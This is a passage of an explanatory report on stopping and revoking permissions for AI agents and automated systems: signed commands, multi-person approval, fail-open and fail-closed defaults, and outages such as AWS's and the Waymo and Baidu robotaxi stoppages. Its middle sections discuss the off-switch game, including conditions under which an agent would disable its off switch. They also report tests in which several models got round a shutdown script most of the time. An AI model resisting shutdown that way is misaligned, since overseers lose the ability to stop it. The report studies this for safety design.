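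The requests were forged, but the companies' own employees retrieved the data, using access they were entitled to. The same thing could happen with a revocation. If a criminal wrote from a real police account asking the payment firm to suspend the hospital for suspected fraud, and an employee believed the request, the firm would send a suspension with a valid signature. Companies that receive California's geofencing messages also have to guard against fraudulent ones, because officials may send the messages by any commonly available means.

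A genuine command can also be wrong without any deception. The Commerce Department did send Anthropic the letter of June 2026, but officials seem to have misjudged how serious the jailbreak was, which no technical check on the letter would have revealed.

### Ways to check a signal

The basic defence against forged commands is a digital signature. The switch-holder signs each command with a secret key, and the enforcement point checks the signature with the matching public key. The public key can't produce signatures, so breaking into the enforcement point doesn't let an attacker sign new commands. A signature shows only which key signed the command. If a thief uses the key, or its owner is tricked into signing, the signature will still be valid.

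An attacker without the signing key may still be able to replay an old command. Suppose the finance office signs an order on Monday to suspend payments, then lifts the suspension on Tuesday. Someone who kept a copy of Monday's order could send it again on Thursday with its valid signature. To prevent replay attacks, the office can number its commands, and the payment system can reject any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. Shajari's version numbers, which reject orders approved under an old limit, work in much the same way. Commands that lift a suspension need this protection too, because replaying one could restart an agent that was stopped for good reason.

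A call-back means contacting the supposed sender through a phone number or account the recipient already had, rather than one given in the message. It works against an attacker who controls a police officer's email but not the police station's switchboard. Because a call-back takes time, Polish railways stop trains first and check afterwards. Merchel told Radio Kraków that the dispatcher immediately contacts the driver to find out whether the signal really came from the area, and if it didn't, the trains move on within minutes.

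Whether to obey or verify first depends on which mistake is easier to undo. A train that stops needlessly can start again, so the railway can brake first and check the signal afterwards. Apple could not take back an address once a hacker had it, so a company in its position should call to verify the request before complying.

Forged positions require a different defence. A car can check its satellite position against its wheel sensors, cameras and a stored map, which an attacker would have to deceive separately. Even a simple check would catch a jump like the one in Moscow, because no car can travel 30 kilometres in a second. An attacker could instead shift the position gradually, which is harder to notice without a second source. The comparison shows only that something is wrong, so the car may still not know where it is.

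Logs let investigators trace a false stop and help the operator reverse it, but they don't prevent one. They are most useful against insiders, who may hold valid keys and pass every other check.

| Defence | Forged command | Forged condition | Deceived or mistaken switch-holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Blocks it, unless the key is stolen | No help if the trigger is automatic | No help |
| Numbered commands | Block reuse of old commands | No help | No help |
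| Call-back | Exposes it, if the real office answers | Little help | Can expose an impostor, but rarely an honest mistake |
| Independent sensors | No help | Expose it, unless the attacker deceives them all | Help only if the decision rests on sensor data |
| Approval by several people | Attacker needs several keys | Helps if they use different information | Helps if they use different information |
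| Logs | Help afterwards | Help afterwards | Help afterwards |

None of these methods helps against an attacker who jams the radio link to keep a genuine stop signal from reaching the agent.

### Requiring several people to agree

An operator can also give the switch to several people and stop the agent only when enough of them agree. Suppose three people share the switch for the purchasing agent and their errors are independent. Each has a 1% chance of voting to stop the agent when no stop is needed, and a 5% chance of missing a stop that is needed.

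If any one of the three can stop the agent, a wrong stop happens unless all three avoid it:

1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

A needed stop fails only if all three miss it:

0.05³ = 0.0125%

If two must agree, a wrong stop needs at least two mistakes:

(3 × 0.01² × 0.99) + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

And a needed stop fails if at least two people miss it:

(3 × 0.05² × 0.95) + 0.05³ = 0.725%

| Who must agree | Wrong stop | Missed stop |
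|---|---|---|
| One person, with no others | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.0125% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.725% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of three people to agree before stopping the agent leads to fewer wrong stops and fewer missed stops than relying on one person. Compared with letting any one of the three stop the agent, it makes wrong stops about 100 times rarer but missed stops 58 times more common. That may be a good trade for an agent that orders gloves but a poor one for an agent that could break into other companies' systems.

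These figures depend heavily on independence, which is often missing in practice. Three people who watch the same dashboard will see the same false alarm. A forged email may go to all of them. The second person may approve a stop because the first one did, particularly if the first is their boss. Even keys held by three different people are not independent if all three keep them in the same password manager.

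Suppose that half of each person's wrong stops come from a false report that deceives all three at once. Each person still errs 1% of the time, but the chance of a wrong stop under two-of-three rises from 0.03% to about 0.51%, which is only about half the chance with one person acting alone. Adding a fourth or fifth person would barely help, because the same report would deceive them too. Choosing people with different sources of information would help more. For example, one could work in the finance office, another could work at the payment firm, and a third could phone the supplier.

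Waiting for a second approval also lengthens the revocation delay. One compromise is to let any one person suspend the agent for ten minutes and require two to extend the suspension. If the two people's errors are independent, the agent would be needlessly paused for ten minutes on about 3% of occasions when nothing is wrong, and for longer on only about 0.03%.

### When obeying a doubtful signal pays

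Some signals will still be doubtful after every check. Whether an agent should obey one depends on how likely it is to be warranted and on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the stop is warranted, H the harm that a warranted stop avoids, and C the cost of a needless stop. An agent that ignores the signal risks an expected loss of p × H. An agent that obeys it risks (1 − p) × C. Obeying is better when:

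p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, equivalently, when H is more than (1 − p) ÷ p times C.

If one stop signal in eleven is warranted, p is 1/11 and (1 − p) ÷ p is 10. Obeying is then the better choice if a warranted stop prevents more than ten times the harm that a needless stop causes. The program that flags stolen logins is close to this case, since about 9% of its alarms are correct.

The same formula gives the lowest probability at which the agent should obey, which is C ÷ (C + H). Suppose an unverified message warns that a $6,000 order will go to a fraudster, and that holding the order for a day costs $200 in staff time. The agent should hold it if the chance of fraud is above 200 ÷ 6,200, or about 3%. But if the same message is about a $6,000 order for a drug that a patient needs tonight, and the hospital puts the cost of a delay at $50,000, the agent should hold it only if the chance of fraud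 is above 89%.

This calculation treats p as fixed, but attackers can change it. If the hospital receives one genuine warning a month and an attacker sends ten false ones, p is 1/11. If the attacker sends 100, p falls to 1/101, and obeying is worthwhile only when ignoring a genuine warning would do more than 100 times as much harm as stopping for a false one. An attacker can therefore stop the agent repeatedly or teach its operator to ignore warnings. Authentication helps with both problems because it removes most false signals before anyone has to weigh them.

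The agent can also hold the suspicious order, continue with the others and ask the finance office what is going on. A needless stop then does less harm, so it makes sense to obey weaker signals.

### The off-switch game

The threshold marks when obeying is worthwhile for the people affected. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent that wants to help a person would have its own reason not to disable its off switch.

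The model has a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action, and the human knows what that action is worth to her, but the robot doesn't. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Its options have these expected values:

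- acting at once: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for the human: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Waiting is best because the human will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

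The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces human fallibility to a single probability that the human acts rationally. If the human in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, the value of waiting falls to 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 40%. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting at once would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so the human would have to err less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

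Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. They also assume that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. Its incentive to wait is then:

(σ² × r) − (|μ| × c)

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value and σ² is the variance of that estimate. The human's responsiveness, r, measures how sharply her chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot is more willing to wait when it is uncertain, and less willing when it is confident or the human overrules it at random. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

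The sender of a forged signal isn't responding to the value of the action at all, so r is zero and the incentive to obey is zero or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a robot switched off by lightning. Their argument for deference therefore holds only to the extent that the robot can tell the human's decision from someone else's interference, and a robot that suspects forgery has less reason to stop.

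*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a robot and a human each see only part of the situation, the robot may have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, the purchasing agent may have read that a supplier is about to run out of syringes, while the finance office sees only an unusually large order. The office could reasonably stop the order and still be wrong. In such a case, the agent could often do better by telling the office what it knows than by bypassing the stop.

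The robot also has to judge its uncertainty correctly. Suppose it is 95% confident that an action is good when the true chance is only 60%, and the human errs 10% of the time. It calculates that acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists overconfidence and an irrational human among the conditions that weaken the result. It also notes that it is not settled whether training tends to make models accept correction more readily or protect their goals from it.

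### What models do when told to stop

The game describes what an ideal agent would have reason to do, but trained models may behave differently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

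Instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced their rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. In separate tests, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from conflicting instructions, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown mattered. This seems right for most of the models, though Grok 4 kept resisting after fairly clear instructions. The models date from 2025 and the task was harmless, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current agent would act in a dangerous situation. Still, the results suggest that a stop command should state what the agent must stop and why.

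Thorstad argues that a request to stop is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, so an agent that cares about people's preferences should become more willing to stop when it receives one. He compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. Giving a reason with the request also helps, because the agent can check it. If the message claims that a supplier is fraudulent, the agent can look up the supplier.

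Some researchers would rather train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in simple grid-based games, where agents learned to choose shorter and longer runs about equally often while collecting as many coins as they could in each. Such an agent has no reason to resist a shutdown. But Thorstad objects that, for the same reason, it will also give up a longer run that would have done much more good.

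### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers have begun to write down how their models should respond to a stop request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company aims for in training, asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Claude may object openly, but it should not resist through deception or sabotage.

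Under the constitution, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, but warier of requests to lift a restriction than of requests to be more careful. It can often follow a request to be more careful without knowing who sent it, because it would do so even if the request came from an ordinary user. If Claude has strong evidence that the normal chain of authority has broken down, for instance because someone has stolen the model, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not resist being shut down.

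OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the new version adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

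The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already barred models from pursuing self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals. It dealt with forged instructions by ranking OpenAI's rules above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. Text in a web page, file or tool result had no authority by default, so a planted message saying "stop" was only information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice, so this approach has probably survived.

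Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to accept a legitimate stop, and both treat the sender's authority as relevant. Anthropic's constitution gives more guidance than the 2025 Model Spec on what to do when that authority may be compromised. A plausible but unverified stop signal is a hard case, and Mowshowitz's main criticism of OpenAI's revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in such cases.

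Neither approach gives much authority over the agent to outside parties that can cut off its access. If the payment firm sends the hospital's agent a message to stop ordering, the message arrives as a tool result. A well-trained agent would take it seriously as evidence and tell the hospital, but would not have to obey it. To be sure of stopping the purchases, the payment firm has to block the payments itself.

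### Should an agent obey by default?

A stop is most needed when the agent's judgement is at its worst. This is the main argument for stopping by default instead of estimating p, H and C for each signal, as the threshold formula might suggest. An agent that has misunderstood its task will also tend to misjudge the harm it is doing, so it will find the stop signal less convincing. An attacker who wants the agent to continue can plant a message saying that the stop is fake. If the agent stops by default, its errors of judgement matter less.

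Obeying a doubtful stop signal also leaves time to check whether it was real. If it was false, the hospital can release the held orders an hour later, much as the Polish trains moved on once a dispatcher had spoken to the driver. If it was real and the agent carries on, the money may be gone. People can also plan around an agent that always obeys, whereas they would have to guess what it would do if it decided each case privately.

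Stopping can itself cause harm. A driverless car that halts on a level crossing because of a forged signal may kill its passengers, and the US advisory on train brakes warns of brake failure as well as sudden stops. If a hospital's purchasing agent obeys every stop signal, anyone who can send one can easily shut down the hospital's purchasing. The argument for obedience depends on a needless stop doing little harm, which is true for most of the agent's orders but not for a drug that a patient needs tonight.

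The hospital, as operator, can deal with much of this in advance by making a short list of actions that are dangerous to interrupt, rather than leaving that judgment to the agent. The agent would obey any stop signal that passes the checks. It would also obey unverified signals for actions not on the list while someone calls the supposed sender. If an unverified signal applied to an urgent drug order, the agent would alert a pharmacist immediately, and the order would go ahead unless the pharmacist or a verified command stopped it. Some false signals would still delay deliveries of gloves, and a thief with a valid key could still stop everything. But the agent would not have to decide during an incident whether the person authorized to stop it was mistaken.

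## When the signal does not arrive

Checks that detect a forged stop signal do not help when a genuine one never arrives. Someone may have jammed the signal, a server may have crashed, or the message may be stuck in a queue. The receiving system cannot distinguish any of these failures from the normal case in which nobody has sent a stop signal. One remedy is to require regular confirmation that a permission still stands, but someone then has to decide in advance what happens if the confirmations stop arriving.

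A system that loses contact with the switch-holder can either stop the agent (fail-closed) or let it continue (fail-open). Suppose the hospital's payment system checks with a permissions server, run by the finance office, before paying for each order. If the server doesn't respond, a fail-closed payment system rejects the order, while a fail-open one pays for it.

If the hospital's system fails closed, a crash of the permissions server stops purchasing even though nobody has revoked anything. Failing closed also makes the server a target, because an attacker can stop purchasing by flooding it with traffic and no longer needs to steal a key or deceive anyone.

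Failing open gives the same opportunity to people who want the agent to continue. A fraudster who has taken over the agent, or a manager who thinks the finance office is being unreasonable, can block the connection and prevent the revocation from taking effect for as long as the block lasts.

### How much downtime a fail-closed switch adds

There are 8,760 hours in a year. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for 0.1% of them, or about 8.8 hours. If an agent needs five such services and they fail independently, it can work only when all five are up:

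0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5%

The other 0.5% comes to about 44 hours a year. The purchasing agent already depends on a cloud host, a model provider, a login service and a payment firm, and a fail-closed permissions server could easily become its fifth dependency.

A grace period reduces this cost. The payment system remembers the last confirmation it received and goes on accepting orders for a set time after contact is lost. How much that helps depends on how the downtime is spread over the year. Suppose the permissions server has 45 outages of five minutes each and one of five hours, which together make 8.75 hours. For an agent that takes two actions a second, different grace periods would have these effects:

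| Grace period | Stoppages a year | Hours stopped a year | Extra actions possible after a blocked revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 8.75 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 4.8 | 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 4 | 7,200 |
| 6 hours | 0 | 0 | 43,200 |

The first ten minutes of the grace period prevent 45 of the 46 stoppages. The next fifty minutes prevent less than an hour of downtime a year and let an agent cut off from the signal take 6,000 more actions. The whole grace period counts towards the revocation delay, because anyone who blocks the signal at the moment of revocation can keep the agent running until the period ends.

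The 44-hour figure holds if the five services fail independently. If all five rent computers from the same cloud host and fail only when it does, the total is 8.8 hours, because they go down together. But sharing a host makes a backup less effective. Two independent permissions servers, each up 99.9% of the time, would both be down for about 32 seconds a year. On the same host, they could both be down for 8.8 hours, roughly a thousand times as long. Every other hospital that uses the host would lose its agents on the same day.

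### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, two automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud host, updated the same address record in the wrong order and left it blank. As a result, nothing could find DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, at the Northern Virginia site. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* puts the disruption at about fourteen and a half hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, the messaging app Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites and apps went down.

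Some household devices failed too. Owners of internet-connected beds made by Eight Sleep complained that they couldn't change the temperature, and some said their beds were stuck in a raised position. The company soon added a way to control the beds over Bluetooth, without the cloud.

The failure also affected customers with systems in other regions. Some could not sign in to AWS there, and users of Redshift, a data-analysis product, could not run queries with ordinary AWS logins anywhere in the world, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. A company can therefore depend on a service without knowing it until that service fails.

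Designers of revocation can learn most from what happened to the leases. AWS's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes, which requires the database. During the outage, the leases gradually ran out. When the database came back at 2:25 am, a little over two and a half hours after the fault began, the software tried to renew them all. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no procedure for this. They slowed the incoming work, restarted some machines, and had all the leases back by 5:28 am, about three hours after the database recovered.

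The same thing could happen to a company with 10,000 agents on five-minute leases. After a long outage, all the agents would request renewal at once. A server built for the usual 33 renewals a second would need about five minutes to process them, and by then the first new leases would be running out. Making each agent wait a random time before requesting renewal would help, and so would spare server capacity.

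Programs already running on AWS's servers kept running throughout the outage. When a server's lease lapsed, AWS stopped placing new work on it but did not shut down its existing work. This behavior is neither fail-open nor fail-closed, and it kept the outage from being much worse.

The AWS customer support site was also designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Apple had a comparable problem on 12 November 2020. Macs checked with a company server before opening apps, but skipped the check if they had no internet connection. That day the server was reachable but very slow, so apps took minutes to open or hung. A rule for lost contact has to cover late and invalid responses as well as missing ones.

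### Robotaxis that waited for an answer

During the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, fail-closed behaviour left Waymo cars waiting on public roads. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in uncertain cases a car may send a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and it then waits for an answer. No one had revoked the cars' permissions, and the cars could still reach the company, but its staff could not keep up with the requests.

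Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and replies slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

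The total of 1,593 stops makes the failure look larger and simpler than it was. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to count stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

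The remaining stops still did harm. According to SFCTA, someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times, one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Having a single car wait half a minute for advice at a dark junction is reasonable. But a blackout affects every car at once, so hundreds of simultaneous requests overwhelm the people who answer them, and each car left waiting adds to the traffic that the others have difficulty navigating. This is another failure of independence, and testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed it.

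Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called it an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and said Waymo should have suspended the service sooner. Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely. That is a fair reason to let cars finish trips already under way, but not to let them accept new ones.

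Waymo has since set up alerts that warn staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. It can also send cars a message that marks a region as blacked out. Its product director told the hearing that cars which receive this message no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In effect, the company now grants the permission in advance for a whole area. Cars will wait less, but staff will check fewer of their decisions. The message still has to reach the cars, so a blackout that also disabled the mobile network could leave them trying to contact remote staff again.

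A more serious stoppage followed in China on 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reports started at 8:57 pm (Caixin Global, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it had affected at least 100 vehicles (Reuters, 2026). Other drivers ran into the back of some of the stopped cars, but nobody was hurt.

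Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours because his car halted on an elevated ring road. The car's doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. After about half an hour, a recorded message played, citing a "network issue". Another passenger who pressed the emergency button got an answer within seconds, but a third, quoted in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), said that the system kept hanging up and that he needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

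Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars were more likely to have lost contact with the company's servers than to have had a fault in their driving software. A commentary in the Chinese technology press, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states outright that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact. That explanation fits the recorded message and the number of cars that stopped together. It remains unconfirmed, because Baidu had not published the cause or its fixes by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Wuhan had more than 1,000 of the cars in late 2024, so either most of the fleet was unaffected or many of the affected cars were parked at the time.

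If the explanation is right, the cars failed closed in the crudest way, by simply stopping. Stopping in a live lane protects other people from a car that may be faulty, but it also exposes them to a stationary obstacle. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who helped define the levels of driving automation, doubts that a car that only pauses until help arrives has reached a minimal risk condition.

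Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the day after the outage, and customers could not book again until August, when cars returned to a few outlying districts. Authorities also suspended permission for robotaxis more widely and restored it only in July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

China has since approved a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, due to take effect on 1 July 2027. The draft required cars to cope using their own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. In *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, 唐 (2026) reports for the state news agency Xinhua that, under the approved version, a car that needs no human driver must aim to stop in a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic.

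### Browsers that carried on regardless

Web browsers took the opposite approach for years. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a digital certificate to prove that it belongs to the bank. Browsers could check with the issuer's server whether the certificate had been revoked, for instance because someone had stolen the site's secret key. When the server did not respond, most browsers loaded the page anyway.

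Browser makers had practical reasons to avoid fail-closed checks. If an issuer's server went down, such a check would block every site that used the issuer. Hotel and airport networks often block all traffic until the user has logged in, so a browser that required an answer might never have loaded the login page.

The check failed in the situation it was designed for. To misuse a stolen certificate, a thief usually has to control part of the connection between the victim and the website, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. The thief can then also block the browser's request to the issuer. In 2012, Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, compared such a check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The check also delayed legitimate connections, typically by about 300 milliseconds.

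Chrome stopped checking with issuers by default that year. Google collected important revocations and sent them to browsers as a list, which a thief on the local network could not easily block for long. But Yabing Liu and colleagues found in 2015 that the list contained only 0.35% of all revoked certificates.

The industry has since relied increasingly on expiry. In 2020, browsers began limiting new certificates to 398 days. In April 2025, browser makers and issuers agreed to cut the limit to 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. Let's Encrypt, the nonprofit that issues the most web certificates, switched off its server for revocation queries in August 2025 and made certificates lasting about six days generally available in January 2026.

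Like a lease, a short-lived certificate expires even if someone who has stolen its key blocks every connection to the issuer. In effect, the web has replaced a fail-open check with a fail-closed one that has a long grace period. A site that renews its six-day certificate halfway through can survive an issuer outage of about three days, and outages that long are rare. However, a thief may be able to use a stolen key for up to six days.

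### A small allowance for disconnected solar panels

When the signal is lost, rooftop solar in South Australia defaults to something between stopping and carrying on. On some mild, sunny days, the state's rooftop panels produce more electricity than all its homes and businesses need, and too much solar power can overload local wires or destabilise the grid. SA Power Networks, which runs the local network, therefore offers households a flexible limit on how much power they can export. The limit is usually 10 kilowatts per phase (most homes have one phase) but can fall to 1.5 when the network is congested. The company sends the current limit to the household's inverter over the internet.

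An inverter that loses contact falls back to exporting at most 1.5 kilowatts, though the household can still use as much of its own solar power as it likes. A home that would have exported 6 kilowatts for four hours sells 18 kilowatt-hours less, which would be worth 90 cents at five cents each. If 100,000 homes lost contact at the same time, they could export at most 150 megawatts, compared with 1,000 if they all kept exporting 10 kilowatts.

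The fallback also gives nobody a reason to cut the connection, because a household that unplugs its router to escape a low limit ends up with the lowest limit there is. A fail-open inverter would let its owner escape the limit by going offline, and one that stopped exporting altogether when offline would penalize people with unreliable internet.

All this depends on installers setting up the equipment correctly, and Australia's record on this is mixed. In 2023, the Australian Energy Market Operator reported that fewer than half of the inverters installed in early 2022 had the settings the national standard requires for riding out grid disturbances. Compliance improved after manufacturers changed their products' set-up menus. Those figures don't cover the export fallback, but the same installers configure both settings, and a household has little reason to notice a mistake in either. A network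 company can check the fallback setting by using meter data to see whether a disconnected home's exports fall.

### Choosing a default by the harm it can do

An operator can choose whether an agent continues or stops by default when no signal arrives by comparing the harm of wrongly continuing with the harm of wrongly stopping, much as it would for a doubtful stop signal. The comparison also depends on how often a real revocation was issued during a silence. Most silences are ordinary faults, so even a large harm from wrongly continuing may add little to the expected harm.

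#### An agent that pays

Suppose that in one silence out of 1,000, the purchasing agent's permission has been revoked because a thief has taken over its login. The thief could place five $10,000 orders in an hour, so failing open risks an average of $50 per hour of silence (0.001 × $50,000). If stopping all orders costs the hospital $20 an hour in staff time, failing closed is better.

The hospital could instead let the payment system accept small orders from existing suppliers during a silence, up to $2,000 in total. The thief could then take at most $2,000, an average loss of $2. If four-fifths of the usual orders still go through, the delays cost $4 an hour instead of $20. The total cost is $6, compared with $20 for stopping and $50 for carrying on.

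This advantage disappears if more than about one in 126 silences hides a revocation, because stopping everything is then cheaper. A thief who knows about the allowance could push the share above that by cutting the connection. The thief could also cut it repeatedly to collect another $2,000 each time, unless the payment system counts the allowance per week instead of per outage.

#### A car at speed

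A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres during a two-second gap in its mobile signal, and such gaps are routine in tunnels and hilly areas. Braking to a halt each time would cause crashes. Carrying on indefinitely is also a bad default, because the company may be trying to direct the car away from a fire or alert it to a dangerous software fault.

The two harms depend on the car's situation, so no single default suits every car. A parked car that can't confirm its permission can stay parked with little harm. A car with a passenger can ignore a short gap in the signal. After a longer one, it can stop accepting bookings and look for a safe place to stop, using only its onboard systems. Each car then finishes what it has started but begins nothing new, the same rule that kept AWS's running servers useful. If the company had applied this rule when the first traffic signals failed,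 it would have reduced the number of robotaxis in San Francisco's dark junctions well before 5:55 pm.

#### A hospital's medicine cabinets

Suppose another agent controls the electronic medicine cabinets on the hospital's wards and checks each request with the pharmacy's system before it unlocks a drawer. One night, the pharmacy's system stops responding. If the cabinets fail closed, a nurse can't get adrenaline for a patient who is struggling to breathe. If they fail open, anyone with a borrowed login can take opioids until morning.

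Comparing the harms favours opening the cabinet for adrenaline and keeping it shut for opioids, so no single rule suits the whole system. Many hospitals already keep a list of urgent medicines that nurses can take without a pharmacist's prior approval. The cabinet records who took what, and a pharmacist reviews the record later. For opioids, a second nurse on the ward could confirm the request, since that needs no network. These rules allow some wrong withdrawals, and recording a theft does not recover the drug. But they limit the losses to a few medicines and keep urgent ones available when a server crashes.

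Whoever picks the default may not bear both harms. The hospital loses time and money if its purchasing agent stops, but a stranger may suffer most if a hijacked agent keeps running. Operators will therefore tend to prefer failing open or long grace periods, as browser makers did when a blocked page would have annoyed their users and a missed revocation would have cost somebody money. This is a reason for a regulator or network company to set the default for machines that can harm outsiders, as China has begun to do for cars and South Australia has done for solar panels.

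## How an agent should behave after losing a permission

A car that loses permission to use a freeway while it is in the middle lane can't safely stop there, because the cars behind it may not be able to stop in time. It has to keep driving briefly to reach somewhere safe. Software agents have similar problems. If the hospital's purchasing agent has paid a deposit on a shipment of vaccine and loses permission to spend before it pays the balance, the hospital may lose both the deposit and the vaccine.

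### The minimal risk condition

Driving standards have the most developed answer. SAE International, an engineering body, defines the minimal risk condition in J3016, its document on levels of driving automation. The International Organization for Standardization uses the same definition in its standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2024). The condition applies when a trip "cannot or should not be continued", and "should not" covers a car that works perfectly but has lost its permission.

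Under the ISO standard, the car should stop as safely as it can, rather than as quickly as possible. It may break traffic rules to do so, for instance by stopping in a lane. Once it has started the manoeuvre, it can't return to normal driving automatically.

The standard sets detailed requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres. In a straight stop, the car brakes along its current path, and in an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay within its lane. Pulling over to the shoulder is a separate type. In August 2024, ISO registered a project to cover it in a second part of *Intelligent transport systems*.

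Stopping in the lane is easy for the car but leaves it in the way of traffic, as in Wuhan. Pulling over avoids this, but the car must check that its path to the shoulder is clear, which may be impossible if its sensors have failed. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from Britain's standards body, gives an example of each. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might stop immediately.

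The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. The vehicle should normally aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that limit, stopping from 30 metres per second takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres, so even an ordinary stop involves a good deal of driving.

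Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), considered whether a car that can only stop in its lane achieves a minimal risk condition by stopping there. He proposed separating the condition a car can attain from the condition people should expect of it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both standards. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the driving system can do, but it has still failed, because the car could otherwise have been driven to the shoulder.

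Without this distinction, a manufacturer could build a car that never pulls over and truthfully report that it always reaches the best condition available to it. Similarly, an agent that abandons half-finished orders because it has no way to cancel them has done all it can, but its operator should have given it a way to do so.

The word "minimal" is also misleading, since a stopped car may not be in the safest available position. Regulators may be moving away from the term. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed amendment to a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The draft regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

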